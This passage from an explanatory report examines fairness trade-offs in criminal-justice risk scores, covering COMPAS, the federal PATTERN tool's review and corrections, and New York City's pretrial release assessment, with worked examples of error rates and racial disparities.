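| of these, flagged | 200 | 160 |
| Positive predictive value | 300/500 = 60% | 240/400 = 60% |
| False negative rate | 200/500 = 40% | 160/400 = 40% |
| False positive rate | 200/500 = 40% | 160/600 = 27% |

A designer can choose which measure to leave unequal. If group 1's false positive rate were lowered to 27% while its PPV stayed at 60%, the tool would miss 300 of the 500 people who are rearrested instead of 200. Chouldechova calculated that the same adjustment in Broward County would raise the false negative rate for Black defendants from 28% to about 70%. Chouldechova therefore suggests that letting the PPV differ may sometimes be better, for instance by using a different cut point for each group. Even a small difference in PPV allows a much wider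 range of error rates.

The identity also shows how much of the Broward gap came from base rates. In the corrected data, if both groups had had the same false negative rate and PPV, the difference in base rates would still have made the false positive rate for Black defendants 1.73 times the rate for white defendants. The lower false negative rate for Black defendants multiplies this by 1.41 and their higher PPV multiplies it by 0.79, which gives the observed ratio of about 1.9.

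Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores that state a probability, with no cut point. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in either group who receive a score of 30%, 30% have the event.
- Balance for the negative class: people who do not have the event receive the same average score in both groups.
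- Balance for the positive class: people who do have the event receive the same average score in both groups.

They proved that a risk score can meet all three criteria only if the two groups have equal base rates or the tool predicts perfectly.

A short calculation shows why. Calibration makes the average score in each group equal to the group's base rate, p. Let x be the average score of people who are not rearrested and y the average score of people who are. The balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. In each group, then, (1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to:

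x = [p / (1 − p)] × (1 − y)

With base rates of 50% and 40%, x must equal both 1 − y and two-thirds of 1 − y. This is possible only if y is 1 and x is 0, so everyone who will be rearrested scores 100% and everyone else scores zero. If the base rates are equal, the two groups give the same equation and there are other solutions. The simplest is to give everyone the base rate as their score, which meets all three conditions, but a judge couldn't use these scores to distinguish one defendant's risk from another's.

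Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect. The theorem applies to risk estimates from any source, so a judge who estimated risk without a tool would face the same conflict.

### What the theorem leaves open

A company can't answer every complaint about error rates by citing the proof, because a calibrated score can still discriminate. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) gives the example of a bank that scores loan applicants by neighbourhood and ignores their income and credit history. If Black and white applicants from the same neighbourhood default at the same rate, the score is calibrated for both groups. But the bank can use it to refuse creditworthy Black applicants who live in high-risk areas. A careless designer could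 produce the same result by leaving out useful items.

The proof applies to any outcome a researcher chooses, so it also doesn't show that the recorded base rates are accurate. If two groups offend equally but police arrest one more often, the fairness measures must conflict when they are calculated from rearrests, but need not conflict when they are calculated from actual offending. Chouldechova acknowledges this limit.

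A better tool can also shrink the gap. With a PPV of 0.8 and a false negative rate of 0.2 in both groups, base rates of 50% and 40% would give false positive rates of 20% and 13%. The first group's rate would still be 1.5 times the second's, but the difference would fall from 13 percentage points to 7. The tool would wrongly flag 100 people in the first group and 80 in the second, instead of 200 and 160.

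### Which measure should govern?

Corbett-Davies and Goel think equal error rates are the wrong goal. They favour estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible and applying one risk threshold to everyone. The error rates will then differ whenever one group has more high-risk members, even if the tool assesses each person correctly.

Suppose a county knows everyone's true chance of rearrest, which is either 20% or 60%, and detains only people at 60%. For the last two rows, suppose the county could also observe what everyone would have done if released.

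| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People at 20% risk | 400 | 700 |
| People at 60% risk | 600 | 300 |
| Detained, would not have been rearrested | 240 | 120 |
| False positive rate | 240/560 = 43% | 120/680 = 18% |

The county has correctly applied one rule to people whose risk it knows exactly. To lower group 1's false positive rate to 18%, it would have to release about 353 people in that group at 60% risk while still detaining everyone in group 2 at the same risk. To raise group 2's rate to 43% instead, it would have to detain about 214 people at 20% risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that adjustments like these can harm both groups.

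For the same reason, they object to tools that must ignore sex. In Broward County, police rearrested 61% of men with high COMPAS scores within two years, but only 47% of women with high scores. A tool that took sex into account could correct this. Northpointe already sold a version for women, but Broward did not use it.

The weak point in this position is the phrase "as accurately as possible". Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that arrest records can be biased and suggest predicting violent arrests instead. But if the outcome variable is distorted differently for each racial group, the same score threshold will correspond to different actual behaviour in each group. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai use methods meant to separate cause from correlation, and conclude that race causes higher COMPAS scores and that common statistical models amplify the bias already in the Broward data. These methods depend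 on measuring the other things that affect a score, and the public files do not contain the answers to the COMPAS questionnaire.

Unequal error rates can also lead to unequal penalties. Chouldechova shows this with a simple rule under which everyone flagged receives the same extra penalty. Among people who are not rearrested, the groups' average penalties then differ by the extra penalty multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If a flag meant 30 more days in jail, the 21-point gap in Broward would mean that Black defendants who were not rearrested spent an average of 6.4 more days in jail than white defendants who were not rearrested, a difference that nothing they did after the assessment would justify.

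The legal scholar Deborah Hellman argued in 2020 that equal predictive value concerns what a judge should believe about a person with a given score, while fairness usually concerns how the judge should act. She prefers to compare the ratio of false positives to false negatives between groups, because it reflects the weight given to the harm of detaining someone needlessly relative to the harm of releasing someone who is then arrested. The corrected Broward data had about 2.1 false positives for every false negative among Black defendants and 1.1 among white defendants. Hellman treats such a difference as a reason to suspect unfairness, not as proof of it.

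That caution is needed because the objection from Corbett-Davies and Goel also applies to this ratio. The county that knew everyone's exact risk would have three false positives for every false negative in group 1 and fewer than one in group 2. But unequal base rates do not always make the ratios unequal. In the earlier example with a PPV of 60%, both groups had one false positive for every false negative.

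Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, argues that the debate is too narrow because it considers only the moment of decision. Green would reduce both the social disparities that make the groups' base rates differ and the harm done to people who receive a bad score. The first change would bring the groups closer to equal base rates, one of the theorem's exceptions. The second would leave the score alone but make its errors less harmful. If a county responded to a medium or high score with four extra office visits instead of 30 days in jail, the same 21-point gap would mean less than one extra visit on average for Black defendants who were not rearrested. Mayson, in *Bias In, Bias Out*, also argues for responding to risk with support.

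This is a strong argument wherever courts have a milder option that works. The conflict remains for any defendants a judge will still detain, since someone must decide who they are and will make unequal errors in doing so. The approach also requires things that a tool's designer cannot supply, such as better schools or money for supervision. The law may limit the alternatives too. Green writes that US antidiscrimination law would generally bar attempts to replace equal predictive value with another measure, whereas Hellman thinks the law leaves designers more room than they tend to assume.

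### What changed in the tool after 2016

The public record shows little sign that the dispute changed how COMPAS scores people. Northpointe, which now trades as equivant, mostly defended the existing version. A study published in *Science Advances* in January 2018 found COMPAS about as accurate as people with no expertise in criminal justice. equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* says the study was wrong to describe the risk model as using 137 inputs. According to equivant, the model uses six, and most of the others measure a person's needs.

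Two years later, company representatives Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza commented on outside researchers' attempt to work out the COMPAS formula. The researchers replied in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020). The exchange was about how the existing formula worked and how much of it should be public. In 2024 equivant published another defence, *Debunking Misconceptions About the COMPAS Core Instrument*. CUNY's *COMPAS and the Fairness Wars* includes it as student reading alongside ProPublica's work.

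The clearest revision of items involved a separate and much less widely used scale, the Pretrial Release Risk Scale II, which two California counties used. Stanford Law School (2019) compiled a factsheet on it that Northpointe's researchers reviewed. Northpointe built the scale in 2009 and 2010 from the records of 2,831 felony defendants in Kent County, Michigan, to predict a missed hearing or a new felony arrest. In 2018 the company designed a replacement, the California Pretrial Assessment.

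| Pretrial Release Risk Scale II | California Pretrial Assessment |
|---|---|
| Number of arrests or charges for a new crime while on pretrial release | Whether any such arrest or charge led to a conviction |
| Employment status | Removed |
| Time in current community or neighbourhood | Removed |
| Category of the current offence | Whether the top charge is a felony property or fraud offence |
| No item | Whether the person was on probation or parole at the time of the offence |
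| Weighted formula, with weights open only to licensed users and stakeholders | Simple sum of points, open to defendants and the public |

The other items, on pending charges, jail sentences, missed hearings and drug abuse, stayed almost the same. Several of these changes address common criticisms of risk assessment tools, including the use of arrests that never led to a conviction. But equivant attributed the new design to SB 10, a California bail reform law, not to ProPublica. The documentation lists the new items without naming a new outcome variable. The company planned to switch its California customers to the new tool after a validation study due in August 2019.

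Around 2021, equivant released a successor to the main tool, called COMPAS-R Core. According to equivant's *Risk Needs Assessments*, it has fewer items than standard COMPAS and adds up points in a way users can follow. This addresses the complaint that defendants could not see how the tool reached a score. equivant's *Behind-the-Scenes* says that customers wanted a shorter tool with weights that were easy to explain. Its account of the redesign does not mention race, error rates or a change in the predicted outcome. The company still sells the standard version as well.

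Official guidance changed in one state. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's 2016 decision in *State v. Loomis* required written warnings to accompany COMPAS scores at sentencing. The state's later documents give little detail on the tool. Wisconsin's corrections department circulated a handout from equivant (2017) that explains which module suits people in the community and which suits people who have spent more than 18 months in prison. The handout does not show whether the same scores now produce different errors.

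A change in norms could also alter the tool's results. Northpointe converts a raw score into a score from 1 to 10 by comparing the person with a reference population, so a new reference population can move people between categories even if no item changes. The company's 2010 report on its pretrial scale advised each new jurisdiction to set and test its own cut points. There appears to be no public account of whether Broward County has done this for the scores ProPublica studied, or of how error rates by race compare between standard COMPAS and COMPAS-R. To compare those rates, someone would have to obtain a county's COMPAS-R scores and count arrests over the following two years.

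## How did yearly reviews find and fix errors in the US federal prison tool?

COMPAS belongs to a company, so outsiders have had to piece together how it changed. PATTERN (Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs), the tool used in US federal prisons, has a much fuller public record because the First Step Act of 2018 requires the Attorney General to review it every year and publish the results. The reviews found errors that had put thousands of prisoners in the wrong risk category, and the government corrected most of these errors in less than two years. The reviews also found racial differences in prediction that remained after the corrections.

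### What a PATTERN score decides

The line between low and medium risk matters more than any other because it affects both how much credit prisoners can earn under the Act and how they can use it. Eligible prisoners earn ten days of credit for every 30 days of successful participation in approved programmes and activities. Those at minimum or low risk earn five more, as long as their risk has not gone up over two assessments in a row. Over 360 days of participation, they would earn 180 days of credit instead of 120. The credits count towards early supervised release, home confinement or a halfway house. Prisoners at medium or high risk must also petition the warden before they can use their credits, according to *Federal Prisons*, a January 2026 report by GAO, the audit agency of Congress.

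According to the National Institute of Justice's *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021), the Act also requires each review to test the tool statistically and check that scores depend on things a prisoner can change. Each review must compare the recidivism rates of demographic groups within the same risk category, to find unwarranted differences.

### Two versions in six months

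The Justice Department had 210 days to produce a tool and lost part of that time to a government shutdown. In April 2019 its research agency, the National Institute of Justice, hired three developers, including Grant Duwe, who had built Minnesota's risk assessment tool, MnSTARR. The department released the first version of their tool that July.

The developers used the records of 222,970 people who left federal prison between the fiscal years 2009 and 2015. They fitted the tool to 149,269 of these records and tested it on the other 73,701. They measured two outcomes over three years. General recidivism meant any rearrest or return to federal prison, excluding traffic offences other than drink-driving. Violent recidivism meant a rearrest for suspected violence. They scored men and women separately for each outcome, which made four tools. Each prisoner gets a general and a violent score, and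 the Bureau of Prisons uses whichever gives the higher risk category.

The developers set the points using boosted regression, which fits a series of models and keeps the items that improve prediction. The method gives each item a coefficient, which the developers multiplied by 100. On the men's general tool, age had a coefficient of 0.07 and six bands, numbered 0 to 5, so each step up adds seven points, from 0 for men over 60 to 35 for men under 26.

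After public comment, the department issued version 1.2 in January 2020. The new version dropped two items that critics believed made racial disparities worse: whether the person had surrendered voluntarily, and age at first arrest, which some documents call age at first conviction. It added the time since a prisoner's last disciplinary report and the time since the last serious one. The Bureau began scoring everyone in its custody later that month.

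### Comparing the code with the published tool

In August 2020 the National Institute of Justice hired two outside researchers, Rhys Hester and Ryan Labrecque, to carry out the yearly review. They first compared the developers' data files and code with the published tool, and found that three sets of points and one cut point did not match.

| | Correct | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Time since last serious disciplinary report, men's violent tool | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0, 2, 4, 6 |
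| Time since last serious disciplinary report, women's general tool | 0, 2, 4, 6 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| Criminal history, women's violent tool | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 0, 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 |
| Highest score in the minimum category, men's general tool | 8 | 10 |

Prison staff had been scoring people with the published numbers. The wrong cut point did not affect how fast people earned credits, because the rate is the same for minimum and low risk. The criminal history error was more serious. A woman with the longest record and a correct total of 12 would have been at low risk, but the misprint raised her total to 22, which counted as medium.

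Other errors came from the data used to set the weights. The developers had measured age and 11 other variables at release, but staff have to score them at an assessment that may come years earlier. Suppose a man is 28 at his assessment and 31 at release. Staff give him 28 points for age, but the developers' data placed men like him in the 30 to 40 band, which gets 21 points.

The difference in timing matters especially for drug treatment, which prisons tend to provide shortly before release. In the original data, 21% of people had completed it. The National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* shows that the figure fell to 7% when the consultants rebuilt the data using each person's last assessment and updated records.

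The developers had also counted taking part in a programme as completing it. Suppose half the people who start a course finish it, and police later rearrest 30% of those who finish, 50% of those who drop out and 50% of those who never enrol. The rearrest rate is 20 percentage points lower for finishers than for everyone else. But the rate for everyone who started is 40%, so counting them all as finishers shrinks the difference to 10 points. Prison staff then give credit based on this smaller difference only to people who did finish.

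Several smaller errors affected other items:

- The code counted each day of work in UNICOR, the federal prison industries, as a separate completed programme. The item's top category was "two or more", so two days of work were enough to reach it.
- People who had completed both residential and non-residential drug treatment got credit only for the non-residential kind, which was worth half as much.
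- The model for version 1.2 counted disciplinary reports from the whole sentence. Staff counted only the past ten years, but they included reports from pretrial detention, which the model left out.
- The developers had meant to exclude people who died during the follow-up period, but 1,618 of them stayed in the data. Someone who died soon after release could therefore count as a success.

The consultants could find these errors without waiting for new arrests. They reported them within a year of the tool's introduction, long before anyone scored with it could have spent three years out of prison.

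### How many prisoners the errors affected

A regression estimates all the weights together, so an error in one variable can change the weight of every other item. The four tools have 15 items each, and 37 of the 60 weights changed when the consultants corrected the variables and repeated the developers' procedure. The consultants then scored everyone who was in federal prison on 28 November 2020 with both version 1.2, as staff were using it, and a provisional version 1.3. The Bureau's researchers did the same calculation separately and got the same results.

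| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoners scored | 122,891 | 7,778 |
| In a different category under the provisional version | 13,410 | 760 |
| Moved from low to medium or high | 2,337 | 248 |
| Moved from medium to low | 2,793 | 100 |
| **Total on different sides of the low-medium line** | **5,130** | **348** |

About 2,900 people were therefore wrongly classified as ineligible for the extra credits, and about 2,600 were wrongly classified as eligible. These numbers are close because the consultants chose new cut points that kept each category about the same size, so moves in one direction had to roughly balance moves in the other.

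The tool that scores women's risk of violence changed most. Of the 390 women whom version 1.2 rated high risk, only 41 stayed in that category and 189 dropped to low. The doubled criminal history points were probably a large part of the reason. But most of the women who dropped to low on this tool gained no extra credits, because their general score still put them at medium or high risk.

The department corrected the tool in two stages. In the first version of the review, released on 20 January 2021, it promised to reassess all 14,170 people who had changed category. It then limited this to the 1,745 people affected by the misprints alone, because the Attorney General had not approved the new weights. The Bureau was to reassess them by the end of February. The faulty weights stayed in use until version 1.3 replaced them in May 2022.

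The National Institute of Justice argued that the errors had not affected anyone's credits, because the pandemic had kept prisoners from attending programmes. That argument would fail under the rules the Bureau later adopted, which let people earn credits even when no programme is available. The Bureau had also used PATTERN as one factor in choosing who could move to home confinement during the pandemic.

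### Mistakes in scoring by hand

Staff errors affected even more people. The Bureau's researchers compared the categories staff recorded with those a computer program produced from the same prisoners' records. More than 20% did not match, about twice the share that changed category because of the faulty weights. Staff had entered only the final category in the computer system, so the researchers had to check paper files to see what had gone wrong. Mistakes were most common on complicated items, such as disciplinary reports and programmes.

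In August 2021 the Bureau automated the scoring. Staff no longer did the arithmetic, but the scores still depended on the records the software used and how it defined each item. A later review found a new mismatch in one of these definitions. The Bureau was counting people on the waiting list for a high school equivalency course as enrolled, whereas the model treated them as not enrolled. The mismatch affected 9.7% of men and 7.2% of women released in fiscal year 2018. It favoured them by one point on the men's general tool and three on the women's. The review published in August 2024 still reported the mismatch.

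### Why the accuracy figures gave no warning

Version 1.3 used 150,592 releases from the rebuilt data to fit the weights. On the men's general tool, the credit for completing 11 or more programmes rose from 8 points to 12. This increase would be expected if the old data had mixed people who finished programmes with people who dropped out, although other corrections could have contributed. The credit for a high school diploma fell from 4 points to 2, and a disciplinary report in the past three months added 3 points instead of 6.

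The AUC hardly changed.

| Tool | First version | Version 1.2 | Version 1.3, 2014–15 releases | Version 1.3, 2019 releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, general | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.784 | 0.775 |
| Men, violent | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.767 | 0.770 |
| Women, general | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.773 | 0.776 |
| Women, violent | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.750 | 0.745 |

The corrected tool's AUCs are, if anything, slightly lower than the old ones. One likely reason is that the developers calculated the old AUCs from their own variables, which included facts recorded up to the day of release. Staff never have that information when they score someone, so the old AUCs measured a somewhat different tool from the one in use. A reviewer who looked only at those AUCs would have seen no reason to check the code.

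The department had also wrongly relied on the AUC to check for racial bias. In 2020 it reported that version 1.2 appeared racially neutral, citing AUCs between 0.75 and 0.80 for every group. A group's AUC measures only how well the tool ranks people within that group. If the tool added ten points to every Black prisoner's score, the AUC for Black prisoners would stay the same.

The comparison the Act requires can detect such a difference. For the December 2021 review, the consultants tested whether Black, Hispanic, Asian and Native American people had different recidivism rates from white people with the same score. They ran the test for each group on four tools and three sets of releases, which made 48 comparisons. The difference was statistically significant in 28 of them. The tools overpredicted risk relative to white people in 16 of those 28 and underpredicted it in 12.

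Even a small difference can be statistically significant in samples this large, but some of these differences were not small. On the general tool, Black women's recidivism rate was 6 to 7 percentage points lower than that of white women with the same score. The gap was wider near the line between low and medium risk. At a score of 35, about 54% of white women returned to prison or were arrested again, compared with about 44% of Black and Hispanic women.

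Native American people had reoffending rates 12 to 15 percentage points higher than white people with the same general score. Missing records may explain some of this gap. Until recently, tribal reservations reportedly did not have to send arrest information to the national police system. People with unrecorded arrests would get criminal history scores that were too low, and would then seem to reoffend more often than their scores predicted.

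The consultants found much the same pattern in the data for version 1.2, so correcting the code had not caused these differences. They recommended adopting version 1.3 and dealing with differential prediction separately.

Correcting these differences proved difficult. The consultants calculated that scores on the women's general tool would match those of white women if staff subtracted 6.1 points for Black women, 4.4 for Hispanic women and 10.4 for Asian women, and added 15.9 for Native American women. But scoring people by race raises constitutional concerns about equal protection. The consultants also tried adjusting the items that contributed most to the differences. But predictions were too high for some of the five groups and too low for others, so a change that helped one group could make the result worse for another.

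### How higher cut points reduced one disparity

In April 2022 the Attorney General adopted version 1.3 but changed its cut points for general recidivism. The change was meant to let more people earn the extra credits, reduce racial disparities and protect public safety, according to the National Institute of Justice's *2022 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2023).

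| Category | Men, proposed in December 2021 | Men, from April 2022 | Women, proposed in December 2021 | Women, from April 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | up to 11 | up to 5 | up to 10 | up to 7 |
| Low | 12 to 32 | 6 to 39 | 11 to 34 | 8 to 38 |
| Medium | 33 to 44 | 40 to 54 | 35 to 51 | 39 to 52 |
| High | 45 or more | 55 or more | 52 or more | 53 or more |

Two invented groups of 100 men show what this could and could not do.

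| General score | Men in group A | Men in group B | Recidivism in group A | Recidivism in group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 or less | 60 | 30 | 25% | 21% |
| 33 to 39 | 10 | 15 | 50% | 45% |
| 40 or more | 30 | 55 | 75% | 70% |

With the line at 32, 60 men in group A and 30 in group B earn the extra credits, so group A's share is twice group B's. With the line at 39, the numbers are 70 and 45, and group A's share is about 1.6 times group B's. The disparity shrinks because more of group B's men scored between the old line and the new one. The last two columns stay the same because moving the line doesn't change anyone's score or behaviour, so group B's men still have lower recidivism than group A's men with the same score. The Attorney General's report acknowledged that the change would not directly correct differential prediction.

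The real figures follow the same pattern. Under the proposed cut points, the men's general tool would have rated 57% of white men and 29% of Black men released in 2014 and 2015 as minimum or low risk. Under the new cut points, it rated 62% of white men and 40% of Black men released in 2018 as minimum or low risk. These are different groups of people, but when the cut points stayed the same, the overall share rated minimum or low risk barely changed from one release group to the next.

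The change also had a cost, which shows up in the error rates for the men's general tool.

| | 2017 releases, proposed cut points | 2018 releases, new cut points |
|---|---|---|
| Men at minimum or low risk | 43% | 52% |
| Recidivism among those men | 23% | 29% |
| False positive rate, all men | 36% | 28% |
| False positive rate, Black men | 50% | 39% |
| False positive rate, white men | 24% | 19% |
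| False negative rate, all men | 20% | 31% |

Fewer men who did not reoffend missed out on the extra credits, and the racial gap in that error fell from 26 points to 20. But the tool also rated more of the men who did reoffend as minimum or low risk. Whether the change was worthwhile depends on how much harm results from giving credits to someone who later reoffends. The extra credits bring release forward by five days a month, so each false negative does far less harm than it would if the tool decided whether to release someone at all.

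The Attorney General did not change the cut points for violent recidivism, so more people now lose the extra credits because of their violent score alone. Among men released in 2016 and 2017, only 1.3% would have lost the credits this way. Under the new general cut points, the share was 4.5% among men released in 2018. Some men who qualified under the higher general cut points would therefore still not have earned the extra credits.

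### The review of people released in 2019

The latest review in this series, the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024), covers 40,293 people who left prison in fiscal year 2019. The four tools had AUCs from 0.745 to 0.776, and recidivism rose with each risk category. On the men's general tool, it was 10% at minimum risk, 31% at low, 59% at medium and 78% at high.

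The racial differences continued, and the one for Black men grew with each set of releases. The table shows how many percentage points lower each group's general recidivism was than that of white people with the same score.

| Fiscal year of release | Black men | Hispanic men | Asian men | Black women | Hispanic women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–15 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 7.4 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| 2016 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 8.3 | 7.1 | 5.3 |
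| 2017 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 7.7 | 6.4 | 4.4 |
| 2018 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 6.9 | 4.6 |
| 2019 | 6.6 | 4.3 | 9.3 | 7.9 | 4.4 |

Every figure except the 0.5 for Black men is statistically significant. The gap was 9.9 points for Asian women released in 2019, but there were only 96 of them, so it could be due to chance. The violent tool erred in the opposite direction for Black men, who were rearrested for violence at a rate about 5 points higher than white men with the same score. Making the same adjustment to both tools would therefore fix one error and increase the other.

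All these figures measure rearrest and return to prison, so they do not show that PATTERN overpredicts crime. If police catch a smaller share of Black offenders than of white ones, Black and white men with the same score may offend at the same rate. If police catch a larger share, the tool overstates Black men's relative risk by more than the arrest figures suggest. The consultants raised the possibility that the growing gap for Black men reflects changes in how often police arrest each group, but noted that such changes could not fully explain the results for Black women, which were already present in the oldest data.

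The reviews show how well the formula predicts, but not how accurately staff applied it or whether the credits changed anyone's behaviour. Everyone in the 2019 releases had left prison by the end of September 2019, before the Bureau started using PATTERN in January 2020, so the consultants calculated what their scores would have been.

The consultants also checked whether prisoners can lower their scores, as the Act requires. Men assessed at least twice lost an average of 7.5 points on the general tool between their first and last assessments. Ageing accounted for 2.4 of those points (32%), and for 47% of the fall on the men's violent-recidivism tool.

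Some men have little chance of reaching low risk through their own efforts. For example, a 25-year-old with the longest criminal record, a drug problem and no high school diploma gets 75 points for his age and record alone. If he completes 11 programmes, two work programmes and residential drug treatment, and earns a diploma, he loses 20 points but is still at high risk with 55. When he turns 26, he loses another seven points and moves to medium risk.

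### The plan to predict reconviction

In consultations in September 2022, outside experts and advocates urged the department to consider predicting convictions instead of arrests. A year later, the Bureau said it would work with data scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, to build a measure of reconviction for people leaving federal prison. The National Institute of Justice wrote in August 2024 that using this measure might reduce some of the differential prediction, but could not say when the data would be ready.

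The plan had not produced a new tool by January 2026. GAO lists version 1.3 as the most recent and describes its general outcome as any arrest or return to federal custody. To replace it, the department would have to collect convictions from many court systems, refit the weights and get the Attorney General's approval. The last rebuild took more than a year after the errors were discovered, even though the data already existed.

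### What auditors found in January 2026

The Bureau is supposed to assess new arrivals within 28 days. GAO found that it missed this deadline for roughly 14,500 (about 25%) of the 57,902 people who entered its prisons between June 2022 and March 2024. Officials blamed technology problems, among other things. Because the extra credits depend on two assessments in a row, a late one could delay them even if the score is correct.

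GAO also found that prisoners can earn credits without taking part in any programme. The Act ties credits to successful participation, but the Bureau awards them for being in "earning status". An eligible prisoner must arrive at the assigned prison and complete certain needs assessments to reach this status. Prisoners can lose it by refusing a recommended programme, but not because programmes are unavailable, so they don't lose credits when a prison is short of staff. However, two prisoners who take part in no programmes can earn credits at different rates because of their risk categories.

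In August 2025 the Bureau offered 48 programmes designed to reduce recidivism and 73 other approved activities. Only ten of the programmes and one of the activities could lower a prisoner's PATTERN score, so the prospect of a lower score was an incentive to join only those eleven. GAO also found errors in the records of who had taken part, which officials blamed on data entry. The software takes its information from the Bureau's central database, so mistakes there could carry over into scores.

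Even when credits were correct, the Bureau did not always move people earlier. It generally applied all of their credits towards supervised release, but not towards home confinement or halfway houses. It introduced new planning tools in 2024 and 2025 to address this. It also accepted all six of GAO's recommendations, several of which concern better data.

The department's duty to send Congress a public annual report on the Act expired in 2025, and GAO recommended that Congress consider extending it. In the April 2022 report, the Attorney General explained the new cut points and admitted that they would not correct differential prediction. The department can now choose whether to give Congress such explanations.

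## What happens when items are removed or the predicted event is changed?

The 2022 corrections to PATTERN kept its 15 items, but three revisions of pretrial tools replaced many of those tools' items.

| | New York City | Colorado | Minnesota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of items | 6, now 8 | 12, cut to 9 | 7, cut to 3 |
| Predicted event | Missed hearing (unchanged) | New arrest or missed hearing (unchanged) | New crime or missed hearing (unchanged) |
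| Other main change | Much lower cut points for recommending release | New weights and cut points | New weights, and percentages in place of risk labels |
| Stage reached | In use since November 2019 | Researchers recommended it in July 2020 | Courts approved it in January 2023 |

None of the three changed the event the tool predicts, but the Colorado researchers tested how well the same scores predicted several narrower events.

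### How one item takes over from another

Suppose a county accurately estimates each defendant's chance of missing a hearing. It starts everyone at 20%, then adds 15 percentage points for being out of work and 15 for having no fixed address. Groups A and B have 100 people each. In group A, 20 people are out of work, 20 have no fixed address and 18 are in both situations. In group B, the numbers are 40, 40 and 36. The county removes the work item because it worries that the item is unfair to group B.

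| | Points for no fixed address | Average estimate, group A | Average estimate, group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both items | 15 | 26% | 32% | 6 points |
| Work item deleted, old weight kept | 15 | 23% | 26% | 3 points |
| Work item deleted, weight refitted | 28 | 26.2% | 31.8% | 5.6 points |

Deleting the item halves the gap but makes the estimates too low for both groups. When the county refits the tool to its records, the address item nearly doubles in weight, because most people without an address are also out of work, and almost all of the gap returns. The gap reflects a real difference in the predicted outcome, since 26 people in group A and 32 in group B miss a hearing. No choice of items can remove it while keeping the average estimates right.

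Dropping an item does help if it no longer predicts the outcome. Suppose the old tool also added ten points for having no phone, although people without phones now miss no more hearings than otherwise similar people with phones. If 10% of group A and 40% of group B have no phone, the average scores are 27% and 36%. Removing the item lowers them to 26% and 32%, which shrinks the gap from nine points to six. Refitting the tool does not widen the gap again, because the phone item held no information about missed hearings that other items could pick up.

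### New York City

New York's old tool, introduced in 2003, scored six items: a phone, a local address, full-time work or study, whether the person expected someone to come to the first hearing, earlier warrants, and open cases. In a 2014 test sample, it recommended release on recognizance (release without bail or supervision) for only 35% of people and advised against it for 46%, but judges released 65% this way at the first hearing. Among people the tool advised against releasing on recognizance but whom courts released at some point before the case ended, 80% came to every hearing.

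These figures come from *Updating the New York City Criminal Justice Agency Release Assessment* (2020), by Luminosity and the University of Chicago's Crime Lab New York. The two research groups attribute the update to changes in the city and its courts since 2003 and to better research methods. The city also wanted to detain fewer people and reduce racial disparities without lowering court attendance.

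The new tool still predicts only court appearance, because New York's pretrial release law is mainly about that. It counts a hearing as missed if the judge issues a warrant and does not put it on hold. The developers could not tell from the data who came back on their own soon afterwards, so the score does not distinguish people who flee from people who forget.

The developers started with about 1.6 million usable arrest records from 2009 to 2015. They removed cases that ended at the first hearing and those with only minor charges, which left 1,000,169. Luminosity used traditional social science methods and the Crime Lab used data science, and each searched for predictors without seeing the other's results. The search covered about 2,000 ways of measuring convictions, warrants, open cases and community ties. Each team narrowed these to between eight and ten, and together they settled on eight:

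- time since the last warrant
- two or more warrants in the past five years
- any conviction in the past year
- misdemeanour convictions in the past three years
- felony convictions in the past ten years
- open cases
- time at the last two addresses
- a phone number

The new tool drops the items on work and study and the question about the first hearing. It also ignores warrants from more than five years ago, whereas the old tool penalised any earlier warrant. The developers chose a simple sum of points over a more opaque machine learning model so that anyone in court could check a score and correct it.

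The new items barely improved the ranking of defendants, raising the AUC from 0.670 to 0.677. The large change was in the decision framework. For each type of charge, the developers counted how many people had missed a hearing in the 2014 sample. They then set the cut point so that recommending release for everyone above it would lead to about the same number. For people who had stayed in jail, they used the records of similar cases to estimate what would have happened. Among misdemeanour defendants, 5,648 had missed a hearing. The developers chose a cut point of 12, which would have led to 5,836 missed hearings, compared with 1,437 at a cut point of 24 and 7,001 at a cut point of 5.

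The cut points were 12 for misdemeanours, 16 for non-violent felonies and 19 for violent felonies. A single cut point would have raised the number of missed hearings among people charged with violent felonies by 41%. Yet among the people judges had released, those charged with violent felonies missed hearings least often, at a rate of 9.7% compared with 13.7% for misdemeanours. Their cut point is the strictest largely because judges used to release fewer of them, so matching the old number of missed hearings kept the judges' caution in the new recommendations.

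The developers projected these results for the 2014 sample:

| | 2003 tool | New tool |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended for release, all | 34.8% | 88.4% |
| Recommended for release, Black people | 31.7% | 86.6% |
| Recommended for release, Hispanic people | 35.6% | 89.6% |
| Recommended for release, white people | 41.1% | 90.9% |
| False positive rate, Black people | 42.0% | 3.6% |
| False positive rate, white people | 26.6% | 2.7% |

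The gap between Black and white people in release recommendations falls from 9.4 percentage points under the old tool to 4.3 under the new one. But Black people go from being 1.16 times as likely as white people not to be recommended for release (68.3% against 58.9%) to 1.47 times as likely (13.4% against 9.1%). Some difference was likely whichever items the tool used, because 14.5% of released Black defendants and 9.9% of released white defendants had missed a hearing.

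The developers compared the two tools only at each tool's own cut points. Because the AUCs are so close, the city could probably have achieved most of the projected gains by keeping the old items and lowering the cut points.

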